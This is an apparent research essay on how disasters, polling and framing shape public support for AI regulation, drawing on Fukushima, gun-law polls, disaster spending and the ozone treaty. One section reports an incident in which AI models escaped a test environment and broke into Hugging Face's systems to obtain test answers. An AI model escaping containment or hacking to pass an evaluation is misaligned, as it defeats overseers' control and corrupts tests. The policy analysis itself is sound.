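Fukushima changed German policy more than Japanese policy, although the accident happened about 9,000 kilometres from Germany. Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors in late 2010. It reversed course within days of the accident, and that summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, and a previous government had already passed a phase-out in 2002. This fits Birkland's later view that events mostly break deadlocks and speed up existing trends, and cannot create a new politics by themselves.

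Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis. By then public opinion had turned against the exit. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said the exit was wrong and 34% said it was right, so in this case the law outlasted public support for it. The debate has continued. CNA's *歐洲能源變局* (2026), a report by Taiwan's national news agency, says that the far-right party AfD proposed bringing nuclear power back in March 2026 and that veterans of the anti-nuclear movement objected. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports that experts called in November for a new energy policy that includes nuclear power.

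Public opinion ended up similar in the two countries, but Japan could switch many of its reactors back on, while Germany had begun to dismantle its own. A temporary pause on AI after an accident would be more like the Japanese shutdown, because companies could resume when the public lost interest or the cost of pausing became clear.

Concern about a slow harm can fade as well. Wehrmann (2026), in *Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate*, reports that the share of Germans who named climate change among the country's two most pressing problems fell from 59% in 2021 to 32% in 2025. The share willing to accept lower economic growth to protect the climate fell less, from 65% in 2022 to 52%. The first question measures salience, whereas the Japanese polls measured support for a policy, so comparing them doesn't establish that Fukushima had a more lasting effect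 than decades of warming. Floods also killed more than 180 people in Germany in July 2021, so that year's figure may partly reflect a sudden shock.

### Mass shootings and American gun laws

American opinion on guns follows Downs's cycle more closely. Gallup has long asked whether laws on the sale of firearms should be stricter.

| Gallup poll | Want stricter laws |
| --- | --- |
| October 2011 | 43% |
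| December 2012, after the Sandy Hook school shooting | 58% |
| October 2013 | 49% |
| October 2014 | 47% |
| October 2017, after the Las Vegas shooting | 60% |
| March 2018, after the Parkland school shooting | 67% |
| October 2021 | 52% |
| June 2022, after the Uvalde school shooting | 66% |
| October 2022 | 57% |
| October 2024 | 56% |

Support for stricter gun laws was 15 points higher just after Sandy Hook than a year earlier, then fell 9 points within ten months. It was 14 points higher after Uvalde than in the previous poll, then fell 9 points within four months. The polls are national samples of about 1,000 people, so each figure could be off by 3 or 4 points, but the pattern has repeated too often to be chance.

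The low points have risen, from 43% in 2011 to 47% in 2014, 52% in 2021 and 56% in 2024. Each shooting may have produced a small lasting increase in support, or opinion may have changed for other reasons, such as Democrats becoming more united on the issue. O'Donovan, whose work DeLeo and colleagues cite, found that a single event rarely opens a policy window and that experience of several is more likely to. That fits what happened in Congress, where a bill to expand background checks failed in the Senate four months after Sandy Hook. Almost ten years later, Congress passed a more modest gun law within about a month of Uvalde.

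Opinion on guns probably fell back faster than Japanese opinion on nuclear power because Americans already had firm views about guns, and well-organised opponents of gun control responded to every shooting. Opinion on AI is less settled, so it might fall back more slowly after a shocking event, as opinion in Japan did. But AI companies have plenty of money to fund a response.

### Whether voters reward prevention

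Even if a disaster raises support for action, politicians may choose the wrong kind. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters in about 3,000 American counties with presidential election results in those counties from 1988 to 2004. It separated spending on relief, which comes after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning.

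Voters rewarded relief. Healy and Malhotra measured it as the natural logarithm of dollars per person plus one, and each unit was worth 0.454 percentage points to the president's party. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party therefore gained

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 points.

Nationally, this works out at about $27,000 of relief for each additional vote. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, even though they estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. The standard error of the underlying estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, but even $3 would make preparedness a good investment. On average, the government spent $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

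Voters may care less about when help comes than about who gets it. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it funded work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that did.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that people do not want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and told them that more spending might require higher taxes. When participants had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Arguments for relief lowered support for prioritising prevention only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.72 on a 0-to-1 scale. Participants also favoured imaginary governors who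 had spent more on prevention. The survey took place during the pandemic, when prevention was on many people's minds, but a second survey in 2023 also found strong support.

Both studies could be right, because Gilens and colleagues told participants what the governor had spent, while real voters rarely hear about a flood barrier until it fails. A separate survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues add that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

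Mandatory safety tests for AI are a form of disaster preparedness. Most Americans say they want more regulation, but if the tests work, no disaster happens, and few voters will thank the politician who introduced them. After an AI disaster, politicians may find it easier to win votes by compensating the victims than by preventing another disaster.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its AI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the test answers and broke in to get them. Hugging Face had reported the attack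 the previous Thursday without knowing who was responsible, and had contained it before OpenAI got in touch.

The incident meets only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it revealed that worse harm was possible. But it hurt no one whom the public could picture, and most people did not learn of it at the same time as policymakers. In mid-August, most participants in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of it. Focus groups cannot measure what share of the country had, but if the incident had dominated the news for weeks, most participants would probably have heard of it.

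As Birkland would expect, people who did follow the story disagreed about its meaning. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that such models are ultimately uncontrollable. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" but argued that models with such skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Someone could accept any of these views without wanting a new law.

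The companies responded first. OpenAI said it would tighten the controls on its research environment, even if this slowed its work, and gave Hugging Face access to a model with fewer restrictions for defensive use. These measures are sensible, but they leave OpenAI in charge of its own tests. The incident also gave campaigners an example, which Engagious used to argue for mandatory incident reporting.

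### Whether opinion changed after July

The available polls cannot show whether the incident changed opinion. The Annenberg and Pew surveys ended before OpenAI's announcement. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the next large survey, of 5,154 adults.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg | June–July | Does the government do too little to regulate AI? | 68% too little |
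| Pew | Before 21 July | More concerned or excited about AI? | 52% more concerned |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Politico | September | Could advanced AI destroy humanity? | About two-thirds see at least a moderate chance |
| Quinnipiac | September | Prefer candidates who support stricter guardrails? | 71% yes |

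The two polls don't show that support for regulation fell from 68% to 59% over the summer, because they asked different questions. Annenberg asked whether the government was doing enough, while Rutgers made people weigh risk against innovation, which is a harder test of support. Somebody who wants slightly more regulation could say "too little" to Annenberg without choosing "strict" for Rutgers. The Rutgers sample also came from an opt-in online panel.

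Rutgers repeated some of its own earlier questions and found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, while overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. These results cannot isolate the incident's effect, because anger could have risen at any time over more than a year and a half and most of the fieldwork took place before 21 July. The September polls cannot isolate it either. They came after the incident, but also after or around the time of the Anthropic researcher's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

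Researchers could still use the timing of the Rutgers survey to compare people who answered before the announcement with those who answered afterwards. If responses arrived evenly, about 2,950 people answered before 21 July and 2,200 on or after it. The standard error of the difference in support for strict regulation would then be about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. The comparison would have to account for differences between people who answer surveys early and those who answer late.

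A national survey might find no effect from an incident that strongly persuaded those who heard about it, because few people had. If 20% of the public had heard of the incident and support for strict regulation rose by 10 points among them, overall support would rise by only 2 points.

### Would a warning shot persuade people?

The best evidence for the warning-shot argument is that Engagious participants found future dangers more plausible after hearing about the incident. Disbelief had been the main obstacle in several earlier tests, and a real event is harder to dismiss as science fiction than a thought experiment is. Fukushima also suggests that a large enough disaster can change opinion for a decade.

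But most AI incidents will be much smaller than Fukushima, and a contained incident can reassure people. In 2012, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin published experiments on near misses, such as a hurricane that changes course. People became less willing to protect themselves when they saw the near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more willing when they saw it as one that had almost happened.

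The Hugging Face incident can be seen as reassuring or alarming. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, lists several reasons for calm: OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and it could still identify the model and control access to it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Nolan that the models had pursued the goal they were given in an unexpected way and had shown no sign of trying to mislead anyone. But OpenAI had meant to keep the models isolated and failed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that more autonomous models often break the rules their users set.

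Engagious presented the alarming interpretation as part of a script that argued for regulation, so we cannot infer from the participants' horror how people react to ordinary news coverage. A fairer experiment would give two groups accurate accounts, one emphasising the escape and the other the containment, and give a third group no account. If the group whose account emphasised the containment became less worried than the group given no account, campaigners could not rely on small incidents to build support for regulation.

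Repeated incidents might affect public support more than a single one. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported earlier cases in which a model escaped a test environment, and O'Donovan's work suggests that the effects of such experience can accumulate. But repetition could also make escapes seem normal, especially if none causes serious harm.

A warning shot can also direct attention to the wrong danger. After the attacks of September 11, the American government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. A study by Birkland, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, found that this shift weakened the country's ability to manage disasters more than federalism did, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005. Healy and Malhotra's figures fit this account. Excluding grants to fire departments, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59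 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. A cyberattack by an AI system might similarly lead to better network security without much reducing alignment risk.

Gradual loss of control may never produce a clear warning shot. The closest equivalent would be something like the flash crash of 2010, which people could see but which ended so quickly that it was easy to forget.

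## Which policies each framing favours, and which last

Framing could affect which policies people support as well as how much they worry about AI. Someone who expects a takeover may want companies to stop building more powerful systems, while someone just as worried about layoffs may want retraining or a guaranteed job. It also matters whether those policies last, since a law that Congress repeals after two years does little about a danger that may take decades to develop.

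### A fearful warning and a hopeful one

In her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested the effect of tone. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful version described only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

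The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The fearful article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause on some AI development.

All three articles, however, increased support for a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The hopeful article had the largest average effect, but the three effects did not differ significantly. With an average of only 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

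Participants also reported their feelings and how well they thought regulation would work. Those who felt more afraid supported both the pause and the regulator more, and those who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seems to have offset the effect on support by making regulation sound more effective, and readers found it more credible. This explanation is weaker than the main results because Roniger randomised the articles, not the feelings or beliefs. Someone who already wanted a regulator may be more inclined to say one would work.

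Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect". It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to do it. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. One reader of her results pointed out that she used only one article per tone, so something other than tone could explain the fearful article's effect on support for a pause. All three articles were about catastrophe, so we also can't tell whether a story of slow erosion would have led people to favour other policies.

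### When fear leads to action

Roniger's finding about effectiveness fits an older theory of frightening messages. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive such a message first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear, for example by deciding that the message is exaggerated.

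The review by Tannenbaum and colleagues supports part of this theory. Across studies with more than 27,000 participants in total, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something effective about the danger, and 0.21 when it did not. Under Witte's model, a frightening message without a remedy may backfire, but the review found no conditions in which this happened.

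Most of these studies were about health, where people can carry out the remedy themselves. Voters can't set up an AI regulator on their own, and they might believe that safety tests would work but doubt that Congress will ever require them. The review also found that fear worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, so it may be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them involved for years.

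Two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Karadeglija's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* (2026) reports that most people in Canada wanted to ban children from using chatbots, but 60% were not confident that online platforms could enforce such a ban.

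People evidently can support a rule while doubting that it will work. Research on trust in government is also inconsistent. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used American data from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing or banning advanced AI. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no link between trust in government and general support for regulation in its seven countries. This is speculative, but doubt may do more to discourage people from campaigning for a law than from approving of it in a poll.

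### Support for particular policies

Americans approve of most AI policies that pollsters describe to them, whichever harm the policy addresses. Common Dreams reports a September 2026 poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligent AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers testing and disclosure. Data for Progress asked about taxing AI companies to help workers. On harm to children, the Institute for Family Studies asked about lawsuits, and Americans for Responsible Innovation asked about romantic chatbots.

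| Harm | Policy | Support | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | Common Dreams |
| | Independent review before release | 89% | Verasight |
| | Government power to block a risky system | 80% | Verasight |
| Dangers that companies might hide | Publish results of safety tests | 89% | Verasight |
| Job loss | Retraining, paid for by a tax on AI companies | 74% | Data for Progress |
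| | Universal basic income, paid for in the same way | 59% | Data for Progress |
| Harm to children | Let families sue AI companies | 90% | Institute for Family Studies |
| | No romantic or erotic chatbots for under-16s | 82% | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Local costs | Ban new data centres nearby, if the alternative is no AI rules | 57% | AI Policy Institute |

The polls used different samples and wording, and some sponsors campaign for the policies they asked about, so small differences between the rows mean little. None of the polls covered mandatory incident reporting. The nearest equivalent is publishing test results, but a company could do that without reporting an accident.

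Earlier polls on superintelligence had similar results. In a survey from autumn 2025, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The institute campaigns on this issue, but the polling company Verasight got a similar figure that summer in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), where 67% favoured a temporary pause and 16% opposed it.

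Few of these questions concern gradual loss of control. The closest may be one in Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which 74% supported a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control. Such a treaty would help preserve one of the safeguards that Kulveit and colleagues describe, soldiers' ability to refuse orders. But people probably supported it because they feared the weapons, not because they wanted the state to keep needing soldiers.

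### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One of the policies was a ban on more powerful AI that would last until research proved such systems safe.

| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
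| More powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for banning more powerful AI was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Many people who support a pause in an ordinary poll may therefore want government action of some kind. When the September Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down.

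Opponents of a pause could therefore weaken support for it by proposing safety tests. Supporters of testing could also benefit from a more drastic proposal, if companies accept tests to avoid a ban.

The same thing happens with data centres. Navigator Research compared two replies to an argument that data centres help the economy. A reply accepting new data centres with protections for consumers and the environment scored 40 points better than one calling for construction to slow or stop. November's ballot measures mostly offered voters no such middle option.

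How much help people want for displaced workers also depends on the question. When Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* made Americans choose in March 2026, 54% wanted the government to ensure new jobs for those workers and only 17% wanted it to give people money. Local officials had similar views in 2022 and 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found 76% favoured retraining and 58% rejected a universal basic income.

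But people may object to some kinds of payment more than others. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents ticked every policy they would ask for, and the most popular was a payment to all Americans funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres (40%), slightly ahead of free retraining (37%). Calling the money a share of the companies' profits may make it sound less like welfare.

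### Rival arguments and costs

The effect of a rival argument is harder to measure. In an April 2023 survey, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss told respondents that some technology leaders wanted a pause on certain AI research and others did not. They found 51% support for a pause, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. But one of YouGov's versions also mentioned a rival argument and still found 60% support, so the rival argument may not explain the gap.

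The Program for Public Consultation gave people a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Afterwards, 79% supported government tests before such systems come into use, almost the same as the 81% in March 2024. Everyone heard the arguments before answering, so we do not know whether the debate changed any minds, but most people supported testing even after hearing the case against it.

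*Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. The preference was weaker in India and not statistically significant in China. It was stronger among people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. If those perceptions cause the preference, warnings about either near harms or catastrophe could strengthen it.

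Most people seem willing to accept slower AI development. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. Gallup found that 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Competition with China is not an especially persuasive reason to hurry either. Only about half of the Americans in the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

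People may react differently to a cost they pay themselves. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a January 2026 poll in which 37% supported building a data centre in their area. Nearly a third of those supporters changed their minds if it would cost households $5 a month, and two-thirds did at $50, which would cut overall support to about 25% and then 12%. In this case the cost strengthened opposition to building, but people this sensitive to small bills might also turn against a safety law that raised the price of products they use. Polls on AI safety usually mention slower development as the only drawback, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to higher prices.

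### Why some reforms survive

A popular law can still be weakened or repealed later. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organised groups. When such a law passes, the public is paying attention and the groups that lost are on the defensive, but a few years later most people have stopped watching and those groups are still lobbying. Patashnik found that reforms tend to survive if they weaken the institutions that could undo them, and if companies and other groups make investments that depend on the new rules.

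The 1978 airline deregulation law led to the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, so no agency was left to bring the old system back. New airlines entered the market, and existing ones rebuilt their networks around competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but congressional committees could still grant new breaks, and few groups had a strong interest in keeping the tax code simple. Within several years Congress had raised rates and begun adding breaks again.

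Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law changes later politics. In a well-known example, Andrea Campbell found that Social Security, the American pension system, gave older people more time and money for politics and a strong reason to defend the programme. They became one of the most active groups of voters. Feedback can also undo a law. In 1988, Congress gave older people better protection against large medical bills and made the richer ones pay extra for it. Many already had similar cover and were furious about the charge, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

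By these standards, a pause on AI looks fragile. AI companies would have a constant reason to lobby against it, and the people it protected would not know they had benefited. Mandatory testing has a better chance of lasting because it would create testing firms and safety departments whose work depended on the law. Large AI companies might even defend the rules if they put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. In the June 2026 Verasight survey, 43% already suspected a similar motive, saying the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies.

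Payments to workers would be hard to pass, but recipients would fight to keep them. If families could sue over harm to children, they and their lawyers could enforce the law even under a government that had lost interest. Public support for protecting children online also seems to last. Pew Research Center's *Support for a range of social media policies aimed at minors* (2026) shows that support for age checks on social media rose from 71% in 2023 to 78% in 2026.

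It is harder to judge whether local limits on data centres will last. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that politicians in both parties turned against data centres as the centres became unpopular. These politicians could change their minds again if electricity gets cheaper.

If Roniger's result holds up, fear of catastrophe raises support most for the policy that would be hardest to keep in place. The fearful framing would still have some use, because the same article also raised support for a regulator. Stories about job loss may not do better, since the forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment did not increase support for retraining or a basic income.

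### When a new law reduces demand for more

Support for further regulation will probably fall if Congress passes a major AI law, even if people like it. In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm enough. In his model, the change people want is

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of policy they prefer and P is the amount they think they have.

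Suppose Ann wants AI regulation at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, Ben wants it at 4, and the current level is 2. Both tell a pollster that the government does too little. If a new law raises the level to 6, Ann still says "too little", but Ben now says "too much". The share answering "too little" has halved, although neither has changed their mind.

The Annenberg question about whether the government does too little to regulate AI measures R. After a law passes, a drop in the share who say "too little" could look like a backlash when people are in fact satisfied. Campaigners for a second, stronger law would still have less public support. The thermostat also works only if people notice the policy, and they might not notice technical rules on testing.

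### The hole in the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a lasting policy against a slow, invisible harm. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would gradually destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. Scientists and journalists soon began calling the loss a "hole".

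The ozone hole is a region of thin ozone rather than a literal hole. Scientists draw its edge where ozone drops below 220 Dobson units, which turns a continuously varying quantity into a shape on a map. The graph of frozen and unfrozen winters made gradual warming easier to see in much the same way. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the ozone hole caught on because people already knew stories about shields that protect them from deadly rays, whereas climate change had no such image. But the word "hole" also described a real surprise, because ozone over Antarctica had fallen far faster than scientists predicted, while the ozone layer over most of the world had thinned by only a few percent.

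The timing suggests that the ozone hole did less to bring about the Montreal Protocol than people often assume. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before a British paper reported the hole. Governments signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before that paper appeared. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole was not part of the Protocol negotiations, because scientists had not yet established its cause. The decisive measurements of that cause came out about two weeks after governments signed the Protocol.

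The ozone hole may have had more influence on policy after the original treaty was agreed. That treaty would only have halved CFC production, but in 1990 governments agreed to end production in rich countries by 2000. By then the public had a vivid image of the danger and scientists had proof of its cause, so it is hard to say which had more influence.

Comparing spray cans with refrigerators is a better way to separate the effects of framing from those of economics. Both used CFC gases, and the public heard the same warnings about both in the 1970s. Framing therefore can't explain why the American government quickly banned CFCs in most spray cans, where cheap substitutes were available, but not in refrigerators, where they weren't.

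The small number of producers also helped. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and these were a small part of its business. In 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. It and its competitors then developed substitutes for use in refrigerators, largely because the treaty promised them a market. This investment gave them a reason to support the phase-out, and Patashnik thinks investment of this kind keeps a reform in place.

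The ozone treaty was also a bargain for the United States. Cass Sunstein, comparing the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, cites official estimates that the ozone treaty would bring the country benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits would have been $1,373 billion even if no other country had acted. He also cites an estimate that Kyoto's cost to the United States would far exceed its benefits. That estimate depends on old and disputed assumptions about climate damage, but it helps to explain why American politicians treated the two problems so differently.

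Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and almost every company and household uses them. Replacing them was expensive for decades, and some countries' economies depend on selling them. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later after campaigning on household bills. Climate campaigners have had many frightening images, including melting ice sheets and burning forests. A term as effective as "ozone hole" might have helped them, but clean energy would still have been expensive in 1997.

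The most powerful AI systems resemble CFCs in that a small number of companies make them. But a pause would leave those companies without an equally profitable product that avoids the risk. Safety testing is closer to the CFC case because companies could keep selling AI while they did it. Gradual loss of control looks more like climate change because it would come from millions of firms, offices and households that each have a good reason to use AI, and people would have to give up some of the benefits to prevent it.

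## How to describe alignment risks to the public

People who worry about alignment risk disagree about what to tell the public. Some want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others would start with harms to jobs and children, hoping that anger about these harms leads to broader rules. A third option is to warn about gradual loss of control as a danger in its own right.

Opinion research alone cannot determine how speakers should describe alignment risks, because they also owe the public honesty. A good strategy would let them say what they believe, sound credible, and win support for policies that reduce those risks.

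### Saying that AI could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly to get people to discuss extinction openly. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, gives four reasons not to hide behind other issues:

- People notice when a speaker's arguments are not the speaker's real reasons, and stop trusting them.
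- Hiding is probably unnecessary. At one dinner, guests concerned about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry.
- Rules on deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop a company from building superintelligence, although the issues overlap a little.
- There may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this one.

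This strategy assumes that people can cope with terrible news and that most have not heard it. The campaign group ControlAI makes the same assumption. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* argues that persuading lawmakers is easier than getting their attention and informing them. The group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that after sixteen months the group had 125 signatories and about three full-time policy advisers.

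One reader of the founder's post objected that, by his count, only 35 of the 112 lawmakers sat in the House of Commons, about 5% of its 650 members. He looked up five of them and found only one speaking about superintelligence. Politicians give up little by signing a statement, so the total is weak evidence that these lawmakers would vote for a costly law. It is better evidence against the advisers who told ControlAI that politicians would refuse to discuss extinction.

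The public seems harder to persuade. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a preregistered trial by the Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the highest one, rather than percentages of people willing to act. Still, extinction came last, as it did in the Seismic message test, and this time the participants were randomised.

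Both sides may be right about their own audiences. Unlike someone reading a short text, a lawmaker in a private briefing can ask why nobody could just switch the AI off. But an organisation that warns lawmakers about extinction and tells the public only about electricity bills will eventually have to explain why its messages differ.

The plain warning leads directly to the policy its speakers want, which is to stop the race to superintelligence, but that policy or anything close to it is hard to get. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes an argument with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too mild to be believable, because people who expected everyone to die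 would hardly ask for annual safety reports.

The friend's view gets some support from SB 53, a weaker law that California passed in 2025. It makes the leading AI developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. But AI had become more prominent over the intervening year, so the milder wording may not be why the law passed. Soares could also reply that a reporting law does not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

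Even a pause would not be enough by itself. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that people who want to slow AI down seldom explain why slower development would be more careful. Campaigners for a pause need to explain this, for example by listing the safety problems that researchers would have to solve before development resumed.

### What happens when the disaster doesn't come

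A common objection to warnings of extinction is that if years pass and everyone is still alive, people may ignore the next warning.

Frequent false alarms can be perfectly reasonable, though. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* imagines a shepherd for whom losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of a wolf, raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever

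p × 100 > 1, or p > 1%.

A shepherd who follows this rule might be wrong 99 times out of 100. A reader of the post adds that the neighbours have less at stake. If a wolf is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they should stay at home unless the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Similarly, someone whose business depends on AI may support a pause only at a higher probability of disaster than a campaigner would, even if the two agree about the evidence.

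Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms do less damage than forecasters fear. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared survey answers from about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States with the warning records of their counties. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because those who often take shelter remember more false alarms.

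Other studies have found different results. Lim and colleagues cite research by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. They trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate, and stating the probability of freezing made warnings more effective.

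Staying silent can also reduce public trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares two cases. Later reviewers considered the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, justified even though the feared eruption never came. By contrast, the failure to warn people before New Zealand's Whakaari volcano erupted in 2019 drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as a raised level of risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that a week without an eruption does not look like a failed prediction.

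This applies only loosely to extinction. Tornadoes sometimes arrive after a warning, which shows the public that forecasters know something. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) points out that people only see apocalyptic forecasts fail, because nobody would be left to see one succeed. The paper examines 79 predictions of climate apocalypse, some from as early as 1970. Labroots (2021) quotes Rode as saying that repeated failures can undermine trust in the science. This is plausible, but the paper's findings concern the forecasts and how widely they spread online, and do not show that trust fell.

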